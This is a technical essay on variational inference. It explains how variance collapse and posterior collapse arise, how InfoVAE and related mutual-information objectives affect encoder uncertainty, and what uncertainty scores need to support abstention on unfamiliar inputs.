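# Mutual-information regularisation in variational models and overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs

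## Variance collapse, posterior collapse and what an abstaining system needs

Variational inference is a family of methods for approximating probability distributions that are too hard to compute. The user picks a simpler kind of distribution and adjusts it to match the target as closely as possible. Engineers use these methods to train generative models of images and text, and to estimate the uncertainty of neural networks' predictions. These estimates matter most when a system can abstain, meaning that it withholds an answer or passes the case to a person or a stronger system when an uncertainty score crosses a threshold. For example, a chest X-ray classifier may receive a kind of scan that was absent from its training data, and its designers would want the score to rise when that happens.

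Variational approximations often fail in one of two ways. Some are far too narrow, so the system is more certain than its data warrant, and others ignore the data altogether. One known response is to add a term to the training objective that raises or lowers mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Whether such a term yields uncertainty estimates suitable for deciding when to abstain depends first on which failure is present.

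### Latent variables and the evidence lower bound

A latent variable is a quantity that a model posits but nobody observes. In a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress each input and reconstruct it, the latent variable z is a short vector of numbers called the code, with a separate value for every input x. In a Bayesian neural network the latent variables are the network's weights, which all the data share. The set-up is the same in both cases, and Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, lay it out for statisticians. A prior p(z) describes the latent variable before any data arrive, a likelihood p(x|z) gives the probability of the data for each value of z, and Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

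p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z) / p(x)

For most models of interest, nobody can compute the posterior's denominator, the evidence p(x), because it is an integral over every possible value of z. Even for a mixture of K Gaussians and n data points, the integral breaks into Kⁿ terms, one for each way of assigning the points to the Gaussians.

Variational inference therefore replaces the posterior with a distribution q(z) from some manageable family, and picks the member with the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to the posterior:

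KL(q(z) ‖ p(z|x)) = E_q[log q(z) − log p(z|x)]

This is zero only when the two distributions coincide. It still contains the evidence, but only as a constant, because log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z|x)), where ELBO stands for the evidence lower bound:

ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Since log p(x) does not depend on q, raising the ELBO by some amount lowers the divergence by the same amount. The ELBO's first term favours values of z that explain the data, and its second term penalises departure from the prior.

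The KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments affects which errors it penalises. The version above, KL(q ‖ p), averages over q, so it heavily penalises an approximation that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly penalises one that leaves out regions where the posterior has plenty. KL(p ‖ q) would penalise such omissions heavily, but computing it requires averaging over the posterior, which is intractable.

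### Variance collapse

The most common manageable family is the mean-field family, in which q treats all latent variables as independent. If the true posterior covers two Gaussian quantities, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, how wide is the best independent approximation?

Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, give the general answer for Gaussians. Write Σ for the true covariance matrix, Ψ for the diagonal covariance of the approximation and n for the number of quantities. Once the means agree, the divergence is

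KL(q ‖ p) = ½ [trace(ΨΣ⁻¹) − log |ΨΣ⁻¹| − n]

Setting its derivative to zero gives each variance as one over the matching diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹. In the example that entry is 1/(1 − 0.81), so the approximation gives each quantity a variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, although the true variance is 1. A variance of 0.19 would be correct for one quantity if the other were known, but neither is known here. A 95% interval built from the approximation therefore contains the true value about 61% of the time.

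This shortfall is called variance collapse, or underdispersion. Better optimisation does not fix it, because the overconfident fit has the lower divergence. An independent approximation with the correct variances of 1 has a divergence of 3.43 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), whereas the one with variances of 0.19 has a divergence of 0.83 nats.

Changing the divergence moves the error elsewhere. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, proved that when the true distribution has correlations, an independent approximation can match at most one of three measures of its spread: the variances, the precisions (the diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹) and the determinant of the covariance matrix, which for Gaussians fixes the entropy. For the pair with correlation 0.9 their results give these values:

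| | Variance of each quantity | Precision of each quantity | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posterior | 1 | 5.26 | 0.19 |
| Best fit by KL(q ‖ p), as in the ELBO | 0.19 | 5.26 | 0.036 |
| Best fit by a Rényi divergence of suitable order | 0.44 | 2.29 | 0.19 |
| Best fit by KL(p ‖ q) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A Rényi divergence generalises the KL divergence and lies between its two directions. No row matches the truth in every column, so a user must decide which kind of uncertainty the application needs.

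A small divergence does not guarantee accurate variances either. Margossian and Saul considered many Gaussian variables that all share the same correlation ε. As the number of variables grows, the entropy gap per variable shrinks to zero, but every variance stays too small by a factor of 1 − ε, a tenfold error at a correlation of 0.9. In their experiments on non-Gaussian posteriors, some individual variances came out too large, although the variances still shrank on average.

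An approximation can also be too narrow because it misses whole alternatives. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, studied posteriors made of two separate clumps, one where both coordinates are low and one where both are high. An approximation that treats the coordinates as independent can cover both clumps only by also putting probability on "one low, one high", where the posterior has almost none. The KL divergence penalises this heavily, so the best fit covers only one clump. In their example, with centres at (−3, −3) and (3, 3), the clump it covered depended on where the optimisation started. They propose rotating the coordinates before fitting, which works for two clumps, and leave the general case open. For a system that ought to hesitate between two explanations of its data, this failure is arguably worse than a variance of 0.19,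 because the approximation leaves out one explanation entirely.

### Posterior collapse

A code can also fail in the opposite direction, through posterior collapse, in which the distribution of the code given an input widens until it equals the prior. The code is then random noise with the same distribution for every input.

With a one-dimensional code and a standard Gaussian prior, the encoder in a model that uses its code might give each input a narrow distribution with variance 0.05, around a mean that varies across inputs with variance 0.95. In a collapsed model, every input gets mean 0 and variance 1. Over the whole data set the codes have variance 1 in both models, so a histogram of codes could look identical. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) gives a bound that separates the two. If the encoder's noise variance σ² is the same for all inputs and the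 means have variance V, the mutual information between input and code is at most ½ log(1 + V/σ²). This bound is 1.5 nats in the first model and zero in the collapsed one. The collapsed model's encoder variance is too large, at twenty times that of the first model.

In practice collapse is usually partial. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, count a dimension as (ε, δ)-collapsed when its KL divergence from the prior is below ε for at least a share 1 − δ of inputs. They trained autoencoders with 200 code dimensions on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and varied the noise variance that the decoder assumes in each pixel. With ε and δ both at 0.01, 89.88% of the dimensions collapsed at a noise variance of 10, 27.38% at 1 and none at 0.01. Intuitively, a model needs the code less when it can attribute more of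 the variation in pixels to noise. The model with no collapsed dimensions still had a much worse ELBO, about −38,600 compared with about −1,022 at a noise variance of 1.

A collapsed posterior can be correct for its own model, so "too large" does not always apply. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proved that the exact posterior equals the prior if and only if the likelihood does not depend on the latent variable. Their example is data from two well-separated clusters and a very flexible model whose latent variable is a cluster label. One best-fitting solution assigns each label to one cluster. Another has the same likelihood but lets each label generate the whole data set, so the label carries no information and even exact inference returns the prior. Lucas and colleagues reached a related result for linear autoencoders, where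 the ELBO adds no bad local optima beyond those of the exact likelihood.

Variance collapse is an approximation error in which q is narrower than the true posterior. Posterior collapse is more often a property of the fitted model, though an overly restrictive q can also cause it. A collapsed dimension can still carry some information. Clapham and colleagues found that, in some models, class labels could be predicted from the tiny remaining variation in the encoder's means, even though the noise in the sampled code is much larger than that variation.

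### What the average KL term contains

A short calculation links posterior collapse to mutual information. Training an autoencoder maximises the ELBO averaged over the training inputs, so the penalty that matters is the average of KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)). Let q(z) be the aggregate posterior, the average of the code distributions q(z|x) over all training inputs. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm splits the penalty in two:

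E_x[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))] = E[log q(z|x)/p(z)]

= E[log q(z|x)/q(z)] + E[log q(z)/p(z)]

= I_q(x;z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The averages on the right run over a random training input and a code drawn for it. I_q(x;z) is the mutual information between the input and its code. It is zero when codes are independent of inputs, and with N distinct training inputs it is at most log N, or 11.0 nats for 60,000 images. At that maximum, each code identifies the image it came from. The other term measures how far the overall distribution of codes is from the prior.

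The ordinary ELBO therefore already contains an information penalty, with a weight of 1. The reconstruction term counteracts it, because a decoder needs informative codes. When the reconstruction term is too weak to offset the penalty, the posterior can collapse. Changing the KL weight scales the information penalty together with the term that keeps the overall distribution of codes near the prior. InfoVAE, a modified objective for autoencoders, weights the two separately, so a designer can remove the information penalty or turn it into a reward while still keeping that distribution near the prior.

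Mutual information equals the entropy of the aggregate posterior minus the average entropy of the individual code distributions. If the aggregate stays at the prior, a reward for mutual information therefore favours lower entropy in the individual codes, which for Gaussian codes generally means smaller variances. This helps when a code has collapsed and has variance 1, but it is the wrong change for an approximation that gives a variance of 0.19 where the true value is 1. A remedy for posterior collapse may therefore fail to fix variance collapse, or even make it worse.

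A further limit is that every average in the identity is taken over the training data, so neither term directly constrains the code of an unfamiliar input.

### Three quantities called mutual information

So far the latent variable has been a code. When it is a network's weights, "the mutual information between latent and observed variables" can mean something quite different, and papers on uncertainty use the phrase for three separate quantities.

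The mutual information between an input and its code is the I_q(x;z) in the identity above, an average over training inputs. A designer can raise or lower it during training.

The mutual information between the training data and the weights measures how much a trained network's weights reveal about the particular data set that produced them. The same algebra applies, with the data set in place of x and the weights in place of z. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* (2019) gives the general rule that mutual information is at most the average KL divergence to any fixed prior, with equality when the prior is the true marginal distribution. However, the average is now over data sets that might have arisen, and an engineer normally has just one. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) describes bounds based on this mutual information as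 "notoriously hard to estimate".

The information that the weights hold about the data is easier to limit than to measure. Kunze, Kirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Gaussian Mean Field Regularizes by Limiting Learned Information*, showed that a mean-field Gaussian approximation over weights is equivalent to a single best estimate in a model with added noise, and that the noise caps the information the weights can take from the data. At the standard KL weight of 1, the cap is 0.45 bits per parameter, and a larger KL weight lowers it. On 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, lowering the cap reduced overfitting until the noise overwhelmed the signal. They also stress that the weights can still memorise data when the information in a code is limited, so controlling I_q(x;z) does not control the information in the weights.

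*Between a prediction and the weights, at one input.* This one is a score for a single case, computed after training, and the name used for it from here on is predictive disagreement. Draw many plausible sets of weights w from the approximate posterior, let each network predict the label y, and compute

I(y;w|x) = H[average prediction] − average of H[each prediction]

where H is entropy. Suppose two equally plausible networks face an image. If one gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the average is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, while each network alone has an entropy of only 0.06. The disagreement is 0.64 nats. If both networks answer 0.5, the total entropy is again 0.69 but the disagreement is zero, because both regard the image as ambiguous. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) shows that the score equals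 the average KL divergence from each network's prediction to the pooled one. The entropy of the pooled prediction, of which disagreement is one part, is the most widely accepted measure of predictive uncertainty according to *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024).

Variance collapse threatens this third quantity directly. If the distribution over weights shrinks to a point, all the sampled networks are the same network and the disagreement is zero at every input, familiar or not. (Narrow weights do not always mean narrow predictions, a complication for the section on weight distributions.)

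Predictive disagreement has drawn criticism even where the weight distribution is sound. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that a model can be uncertain about its parameters without being uncertain about the predictions of interest, since some parameters hardly affect those predictions. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) treats predictive disagreement as an estimate of how much the model's uncertainty would fall in the long run with more data. In the settings it studied, disagreement tended to be a worse estimate of this than predictive entropy, but it was a better guide for choosing which examples to label next.

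### What abstention needs from a score

Abstention is a different job again, and four measures bear on it.

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Bad cases are unfamiliar inputs in studies of detection and wrong answers in studies of error prediction, so AUROCs from the two kinds of study measure different things.

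An AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one. A more practical measure is the share of unfamiliar inputs the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept, say, 95% of familiar ones. The two measures can differ sharply. A detector that scores 90% of unfamiliar inputs above every familiar one and the other 10% below every familiar one has an AUROC of 0.9 and falsely accepts 10% of unfamiliar inputs. A detector that scores every unfamiliar input just above 90% of the familiar ones also has an AUROC of 0.9, but it accepts every unfamiliar input.

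Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Good ranking does not guarantee calibration. For example, squaring every confidence value preserves the order, and therefore the AUROC, but makes calibrated probabilities wrong. A rule such as "escalate below 90% confidence" requires confidence to stay calibrated under shift, meaning a change in the inputs after deployment. Calibration on familiar test data is only weak evidence that it will.

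Finally, an evaluation can plot the error rate among answered cases against the share of cases answered. This comes closest to the decision an operator faces, because a system that escalates every case makes no errors but is useless. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) use a similar curve in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. They sort cases from least to most uncertain, track the accuracy of the retained share, and scale the area under the curve so that random ordering scores 0 and perfect ordering scores 1.

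Experiments by Postels and colleagues suggest that an uncertainty score should not be judged only by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. The experiments covered methods that use one network with fixed weights and read uncertainty from its internal features or from a modified output layer. One of them, DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), fits a Gaussian mixture to the features of the training images and treats a low density as a sign of unfamiliarity. Such methods detect unfamiliar inputs well. Postels and colleagues tested whether the scores also separate right answers from wrong ones as familiar images degrade, using CIFAR-10 test images under 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

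DDU reached an AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.782 for the entropy of an ordinary classifier's output probabilities, which needs no extra computation, and 0.850 for an ensemble of separately trained networks. The DDU network and the ordinary one were almost equally accurate on clean images, at 88.4% and 88.2%, so a weaker classifier does not explain the gap. In simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, the DDU score fell to 0.467, slightly worse than abstaining at random. Postels and colleagues call the property they measured calibration, but it is a ranking of right and wrong answers. Most of the methods don't produce probabilities that could be checked for calibration in the strict sense.

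The gap arises because detecting unfamiliar images does not involve the classifier's answers. One could build a perfect detector without knowing what the classifier predicts. But such a detector would not show which answers are right, because a network may well recognise a cat through heavy blur and may misclassify a clean, typical photograph that lies on the border between two classes. Features carry much information about an image that has no bearing on whether the prediction is correct, and a density over features is affected by all of it. Among the single-network methods, only SNGP, which computes its uncertainty from the predictive distribution, beat the ordinary classifier's entropy on both ranking measures, for both the ten-class images and a harder hundred-class set.

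## InfoVAE: rewarding mutual information in a variational autoencoder

In *InfoVAE*, Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017) proposed weighting the two parts of the average KL penalty separately to correct two faults they found in the ELBO. Training on the ELBO can make the encoder's distribution q(z|x) badly wrong, and it can also leave the code empty. The mutual-information reward is meant to prevent the empty code. A separate term addresses the wrong distributions, so the reward is not designed to widen an approximation that is too narrow.

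### Two faults in the ELBO

A data set of just two numbers, −1 and 1, is enough to produce a badly wrong encoder. Suppose the encoder maps x = 1 to a Gaussian with mean c and standard deviation s, and x = −1 to its mirror image around −c. The decoder predicts 1 when z is positive and −1 when z is negative, with a noise level σ that training can also adjust. Large reconstruction errors then occur only when a code lands on the wrong side of zero. If ε is the probability of that, the best σ is 2√ε, and the reconstruction term equals −½ log ε plus a constant. For a Gaussian this grows roughly as c²/4s². The KL penalty is

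½(c² + s² − 1) − log s

which rises far more slowly as s shrinks. Training therefore does best by sending c to infinity and s to zero, and the ELBO has no upper limit.

With c = 2 and s = 0.1, for example, the penalty is 3.8 nats and the reconstruction term is about 100. The exact posterior for x = 1 under this decoder is the positive half of a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0.80 and variance 0.36, while the encoder's distribution has mean 2 and variance 0.01. So the ordinary ELBO, without any reward, has produced variance collapse. The mean-field assumption did not cause this, since there is only one latent variable.

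Very little of that penalty is mutual information. With two inputs, the mutual information between input and code is at most log 2 = 0.69 nats, and it reaches that maximum as soon as the two code distributions stop overlapping. The other 3.1 nats measure the mismatch between the aggregate posterior q(z) and the prior, so the natural remedy is to penalise that mismatch more heavily.

Zhao and colleagues give another reason why training favours fitting the data over the code. If a model's mean is off by ε in each of n dimensions, the KL divergence is nε²/2. The same error per dimension therefore produces a divergence 78 times as large for an image of 784 pixels as for a code of ten numbers, so a model of limited capacity will fit the pixels first.

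Flexible decoders cause the empty code. PixelCNN, a network that generates an image one pixel at a time from the pixels before it, can model images well with no code. If the decoder produces the right distribution of images whatever the value of z, it fits the data perfectly and the exact posterior equals the prior, as in the two-cluster example of Wang and colleagues. An encoder that outputs the prior for every image then matches the exact posterior too, so a model with an empty code is a global optimum of the objective.

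In *Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives to Prevent Posterior Collapse*, Melis, György and Blunsom (2020) proved that a model can fit the data perfectly with an unused code only if the data satisfy the decoder's independence assumptions. A decoder that treats pixels as independent given the code cannot fit real images perfectly without using the code, because their pixels are correlated. A decoder that predicts each word or pixel from all the previous ones makes no such assumption, which is why collapse is such a problem in language modelling.

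### The objective and its special cases

The decomposition of the average KL term gives the ELBO as

E[log p(x|z)] − I_q(x;z) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

InfoVAE adds a reward α I_q(x;z) and raises the weight on the mismatch from 1 to λ:

E[log p(x|z)] − (1 − α) I_q(x;z) − λ KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Nobody can easily compute the mutual information here, because q(z) is a mixture with one component for every training input. But the mutual information equals the average KL penalty minus the mismatch, and substituting this gives a form that an engineer can train:

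E[log p(x|z)] − (1 − α) E_x[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))] − (α + λ − 1) KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first two terms are those of an ordinary variational autoencoder, except that the KL term is weighted by 1 − α. The last term compares two distributions that are easy to sample from, so its KL divergence can be replaced with any other divergence that can be estimated from samples.

Several known methods are special cases:

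| Setting | Method | Net weight of the information penalty |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0, λ = 1 | Ordinary ELBO | 1 |
| λ = 1 − α | β-VAE, which has a single adjustable KL weight | 1 − α |
| α = 1, λ = 1, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence | Adversarial autoencoder | 0 |

In a β-VAE, penalising the mismatch ten times as heavily as usual requires setting α to −9, which penalises information ten times as heavily too. At α = 1, the reward exactly cancels the ELBO's penalty on information, so only the reconstruction term determines how much information the code carries.

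### What the experiments tested

Zhao and colleagues recommend α = 0 for simple decoders and α = 1 for flexible ones, with λ large enough that the losses on codes and images are similar in scale. In most of their experiments, they estimate the mismatch with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity among codes and among prior samples with the similarity between codes and prior samples.

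On the two-number data set, ELBO training pushed the codes away from zero, as predicted, but InfoVAE training with λ = 500 did not. The next test used between 500 and 50,000 MNIST digits and λ = 1,000. Taken together, the codes from ELBO training were too spread out, especially when there were few training images. With 500 images, the ELBO-trained model reconstructed digits sharply but produced poor images from prior samples. Its encoder distributions were also further from the exact posteriors than InfoVAE's.

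All of those runs used α = 0, so they had no information reward, and their gains came from matching the aggregate posterior to the prior. Zhao and colleagues call the ELBO's failure "variance overestimation". The term can mislead because it refers to the spread of all the codes together. In the two-number example, that spread is too large because the individual distributions are far apart, even though each one is far too narrow.

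The mutual-information reward is active in the runs with a PixelCNN decoder, where α = 1 and λ = 1,000. The ELBO model's codes held almost no information, and a classifier trained on them did no better than guessing. The InfoVAE codes were usable for classification, though those from an unregularised autoencoder worked better when the code had few dimensions. The average negative log-likelihood of test digits (lower is better) was 82.75 for the ELBO, 80.76 for InfoVAE with MMD, and 81.47 and 82.21 for InfoVAE with two other divergences. InfoVAE therefore prevented posterior collapse without worsening the fit. But Zhao and colleagues compared encoders with exact posteriors only in the α = 0 runs, so these results don't show whether the InfoVAE codes had the right variances.

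### From collapsed to too narrow

A model small enough to solve by hand can answer that. Let z come from a standard Gaussian, and let x equal z plus noise of variance 1. The decoder is fixed and correct, and the exact posterior for any x has mean x/2 and variance 0.5. Take λ = 1 − α, so that the mismatch term drops out and only the KL weight changes. For an encoder with mean m and variance s², the objective at one input is, up to a constant,

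−½[(x − m)² + s²] − ½(1 − α)[m² + s² − 1 − log s²]

Setting the derivatives to zero gives m = x/(2 − α) and

s² = (1 − α)/(2 − α)

| α | Encoder variance | Information in the code (nats) | Variance of all codes together | 95% intervals that contain the true z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 (exact) | 0.35 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 1.22 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.48 | 1.74 | 48% |

The encoder was exactly right before the reward was added, and the reward makes it overconfident. At α = 0.9, the codes as a whole also spread too widely. A large λ pulls their overall distribution back towards the prior, but it makes the encoder variances even smaller. If λ is so large that the aggregate posterior must equal the prior, the best encoder variance is 0.30 at α = 0.5 and 0.07 at α = 0.9. At α = 1, the setting recommended for flexible decoders, the best variance is zero for every λ, so the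 encoder maps each input to a single point.

The code in that example has not collapsed, so the example cannot show collapse being cured. Showing that requires a model that does collapse, and a recent result gives the condition for this. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, studied decoders that output an image plus Gaussian noise of fixed variance. They found that the collapsed solution becomes stable when the KL weight times the noise variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most. Experiments supported this. For CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 8 × 8 grey pixels, the largest eigenvalue was 23.78, and the KL term fell to zero when the noise variance was close to that value. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, they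 held the noise variance at 1 and raised the KL weight instead, and the model collapsed near the predicted weight of 22.15.

Suppose the data have variance 2 and the decoder is x = az plus noise of variance 3, where training chooses a. At α = 0, the noise variance exceeds the data variance, so the best a is zero and the code collapses, with an encoder variance of 1. The reward lowers the KL weight to 1 − α, and the code becomes informative once 3(1 − α) falls below 2, which happens when α exceeds one third. At α = 0.5, the encoder variance is 0.75, whereas the exact posterior of the trained model has variance 0.86. At α = 0.9, the two variances are 0.15 and 0.64. In this model, the encoder is too narrow whenever the code is informative, and the error grows with α.

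This seems to conflict with a theorem in *InfoVAE* that the encoder matches the exact posterior at the optimum for any given amount of mutual information. The theorem assumes a decoder flexible enough to adapt. If the decoder can reduce its noise variance, the exact posterior narrows too, until it matches the encoder's distribution. The encoder's variance is then correct for the trained model, but the model's noise variance may be lower than the data warrant.

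Zhao and colleagues also attach a warning to the theorem. When α is above 0, training can push the objective to infinity just by increasing the mutual information without limit. They report that keeping the encoder's variance from vanishing was enough to prevent this in practice. A finite training set caps the mutual information, so the warning strictly applies to a continuous distribution of inputs. Even so, if the variance stays positive only because a designer set a minimum, it is weak evidence of how well the data determine the code.

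### Underused codes and underestimated variance

Melis and colleagues interpret posterior collapse differently. Their introduction says that the encoder usually underestimates the variance of the exact posterior, that this often appears as underuse of the latent variables, and that collapse is the extreme case. On this view, the two failures are the same problem, and rewarding information should reduce both.

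The examples contradict this claim. In the model with noise variance 3 and no reward, the collapsed encoder does not underestimate the variance, since its value and the exact value are both 1. In the model with unit noise and α = 0.9, the encoder's variance is less than a fifth of the exact value, and the code carries more than four times the 0.35 nats that x and z share under the true model. Underestimated variance therefore goes with too much information in the code. Melis and colleagues support this later in the same paper, where they point out that a collapsed encoder matches the exact posterior and warn that the encoder's average KL term overstates the model's mutual information because the encoder's variances tend to be too small.

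A weaker, causal version of their claim remains plausible. When the encoder's family is too simple to represent the exact posterior, the mismatch lowers the ELBO, and training can remove this penalty by making the exact posterior as simple as the prior. An encoder family that is too simple early in training may therefore help cause a collapse, even though it can represent the exact posterior once the collapse is complete.

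Melis and colleagues' remedy is to reward the information in the model's exact posterior, measured by the average of KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z)), instead of the information in the encoder's distribution, which InfoVAE rewards. They estimate this information by drawing K codes from the encoder and weighting each one by p(x,z)/q(z|x), and they use the same weighted codes to estimate the likelihood of the data. The estimate converges to the exact value as K grows. With K = 1 the method reduces to a β-VAE whose KL weight is 1 minus the weight of the reward, so all the narrowing in the table above also applies to it.

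With many samples, the reward cannot shrink the encoder's variance if the decoder is fixed, because the information in the exact posterior does not depend on the encoder. However, the encoder now only proposes codes for weighting, and its own distribution no longer approximates the posterior well. A system that needs a measure of a code's uncertainty would have to use the weighted samples.

Melis and colleagues first tested the method on data made of 10,000 equally likely symbols, which a model can fit perfectly without any code. With 16 samples for both terms, models fit the data better at a given level of information than single-sample versions. With discrete codes, 16 samples gave almost perfect results, but 64 gave much worse ones. On sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English text, 16 samples lowered the best test perplexity of their smaller model with continuous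 codes from 92.5 to 91.6 (lower is better). The KL term rose from 0.047 to 0.126 nats per word, which is still only about 2.6 nats for a typical sentence. Pushing the code to carry much more information still made the fit worse.

### Estimating the information

Mutual information is hard to estimate for images, and the methods differ mainly in how they avoid this problem. Instead of estimating it, InfoVAE computes the KL term for each input exactly and needs samples only to estimate the mismatch between the codes and the prior. The adversarial estimate of this mismatch, which trains a second network to tell codes from prior samples, converged slowly and sometimes to poor results. MMD was more stable, though during training Zhao and colleagues found it practical only on small batches.

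Contrastive methods use a lower bound on the mutual information instead. For each input, the model must pick the matching code from the K codes in a batch, and the mutual information is at least log K minus the loss on this task. Since the loss cannot be negative, the bound cannot exceed log K. *CR-VAE* (Lygerakis and Rueckert, 2023) adds such a term to the ELBO and notes that this limit is 8 bits for a batch of 256 and about 5.64 bits for a batch of 50. Codes that identify each of 60,000 images carry 15.9 bits, so at these batch sizes the bound would miss about half of that information or more.

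This ceiling hardly matters for preventing collapse, which only requires keeping the information well above zero. It may even help, since a bound that has reached its ceiling gives no further reward for narrowing the code. But it makes the bound useless for checking whether a code has become too informative. Each matching pair in CR-VAE consists of two randomly altered versions of the same image, so the term favours information that survives the alterations. An earlier method that Lygerakis and Rueckert describe trains a separate classifier, called a contrastive critic, to detect and penalise collapse, whereas CR-VAE uses the encoder itself.

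How much a model needs any of these terms depends on its encoder and decoder. Lygerakis and Rueckert paired a small encoder of about 176,000 parameters with a decoder of 439,000 to provoke collapse. They report that an ordinary autoencoder can learn distinct clusters of MNIST digits when the encoder mirrors the decoder.

Another approach is to reconstruct the code. One draws z from the prior, decodes it into an image, encodes that image, and checks whether the original z comes back. This too gives a lower bound, on the information between codes and the images that the decoder generates from them:

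I_p(x;z) ≥ H(z) + E[log q(z|x)]

The entropy H(z) of the prior is fixed, so recovering codes more accurately raises the bound. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) adds a simplified version of this bound to the ELBO, using the squared distance between z and the encoder's mean for the decoded image. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, this raised the share of active code dimensions from 6% to 86%, while the average KL term rose only from 2.32 to 7.84 nats. Lowering the KL weight to 0.1 instead activated 85% of dimensions, but the KL term reached 30.05 nats. The new loss therefore activates about as many dimensions with much less departure from the prior. However, it uses only the encoder's mean, so it does not directly train the variance to be accurate.

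The same experiments show how an estimator's limits can hide differences between models. Across four data sets, most reported mutual-information values lie between 3.8 and 4.0 nats, even where the KL term ranges from about 7 to 458. The natural logarithm of 50 is 3.91, so these values look like the ceiling of an estimate computed on batches of about 50. This ceiling is inferred from the numbers, but it would explain why models with such different codes appear equally informative.

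Livne, Swersky and Fleet (2019), in *MIM*, use entropy to avoid estimating mutual information during training. The joint entropy of inputs and codes equals the sum of their separate entropies minus their mutual information, so a low joint entropy favours informative codes. Their method, the Mutual Information Machine, minimises an upper bound on the entropy of an equal mixture of the encoder's and decoder's joint distributions, and this bound can be computed from samples. They still had to measure mutual information to check the effect, but did so only on small problems, such as clothing images compressed to 20 dimensions, because they consider it impossible to compute reliably for full images.

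On two-dimensional data with a two-dimensional code, MIM produced much tighter code distributions than an ordinary autoencoder. Livne and colleagues argue that this is appropriate because an invertible mapping should exist in that case. However, MIM fit MNIST digits less well. With a standard Gaussian prior and a convolutional network, its negative log-likelihood was 126.85, compared with 80.50 for the ordinary autoencoder. With a learned prior that could follow the tightly clustered codes, the figures were much closer, at 82.73 and 79.66. MIM's codes were better for classification with either prior. A nearest-neighbour classifier was right 97% of the time using them, compared with 92% using the ordinary autoencoder's codes.

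### Newer accounts of collapse and a rival cure

The threshold that Li and colleagues derived implies that collapse depends on the objective and the data, because better optimisation cannot help when the collapsed solution is stable. It also explains why Lucas and colleagues found that more code dimensions collapse as the decoder's assumed noise increases. However, the proof covers only small departures from the collapsed solution, and the result applies only to decoders with Gaussian noise. This excludes PixelCNN and language models, where the code is most likely to go unused.

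In *λ-VAE*, Demisse (2026) examines the course of training and finds two causes of collapse that reinforce each other. As the encoder's standard deviation σ in some dimension approaches 1, the KL term's pull towards 1 weakens in proportion to the remaining distance. With a very flexible decoder, the opposing pull from reconstruction weakens faster, so beyond some point the dimension cannot recover. The wider noise also obscures more of what the encoder has computed, so ignoring that dimension reduces the decoder's performance less. This is broadly consistent with the threshold result: for Gaussian decoders, the data and the noise determine whether collapse is stable, and for more flexible decoders, the type of decoder also matters.

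Demisse's method changes the noise in the code that the decoder receives from σ to σᵏ, for some power k above 1 (the λ of the method's name, unrelated to the λ in InfoVAE). This reduces the noise whenever σ is below 1. The KL penalty still uses the original σ. A formula sets k separately for each dimension, with one adjustable constant δ. On MNIST the number of collapsed dimensions fell from 16 of 30 to one, and on Omniglot from 13 to none. Results on CIFAR-10 with a PixelCNN decoder show that a good likelihood score is not evidence that a model uses its code. The ordinary model and the new one scored almost the same, at 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, but 378 of the ordinary model's 512 code dimensions had collapsed and none of the new model's had.

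The same work reports that the negative log-likelihood on MNIST fell from 97.17 to 78.43, but the ELBO is a valid bound only if both of its terms use the same distribution. Where the formula for k takes effect, it sets the variance of the noise that reaches the decoder to 1 − 1/δ, which is 0.0099 at the δ of 1.01 used for this result. The encoder's standard deviations settled around 0.4, a variance of 0.16. Computing the KL penalty with 0.16 instead of 0.0099 lowers it by about 1.3 nats per dimension, or roughly 39 nats over 30 dimensions. If the test scores were computed with this mismatch, it could account for the whole improvement.

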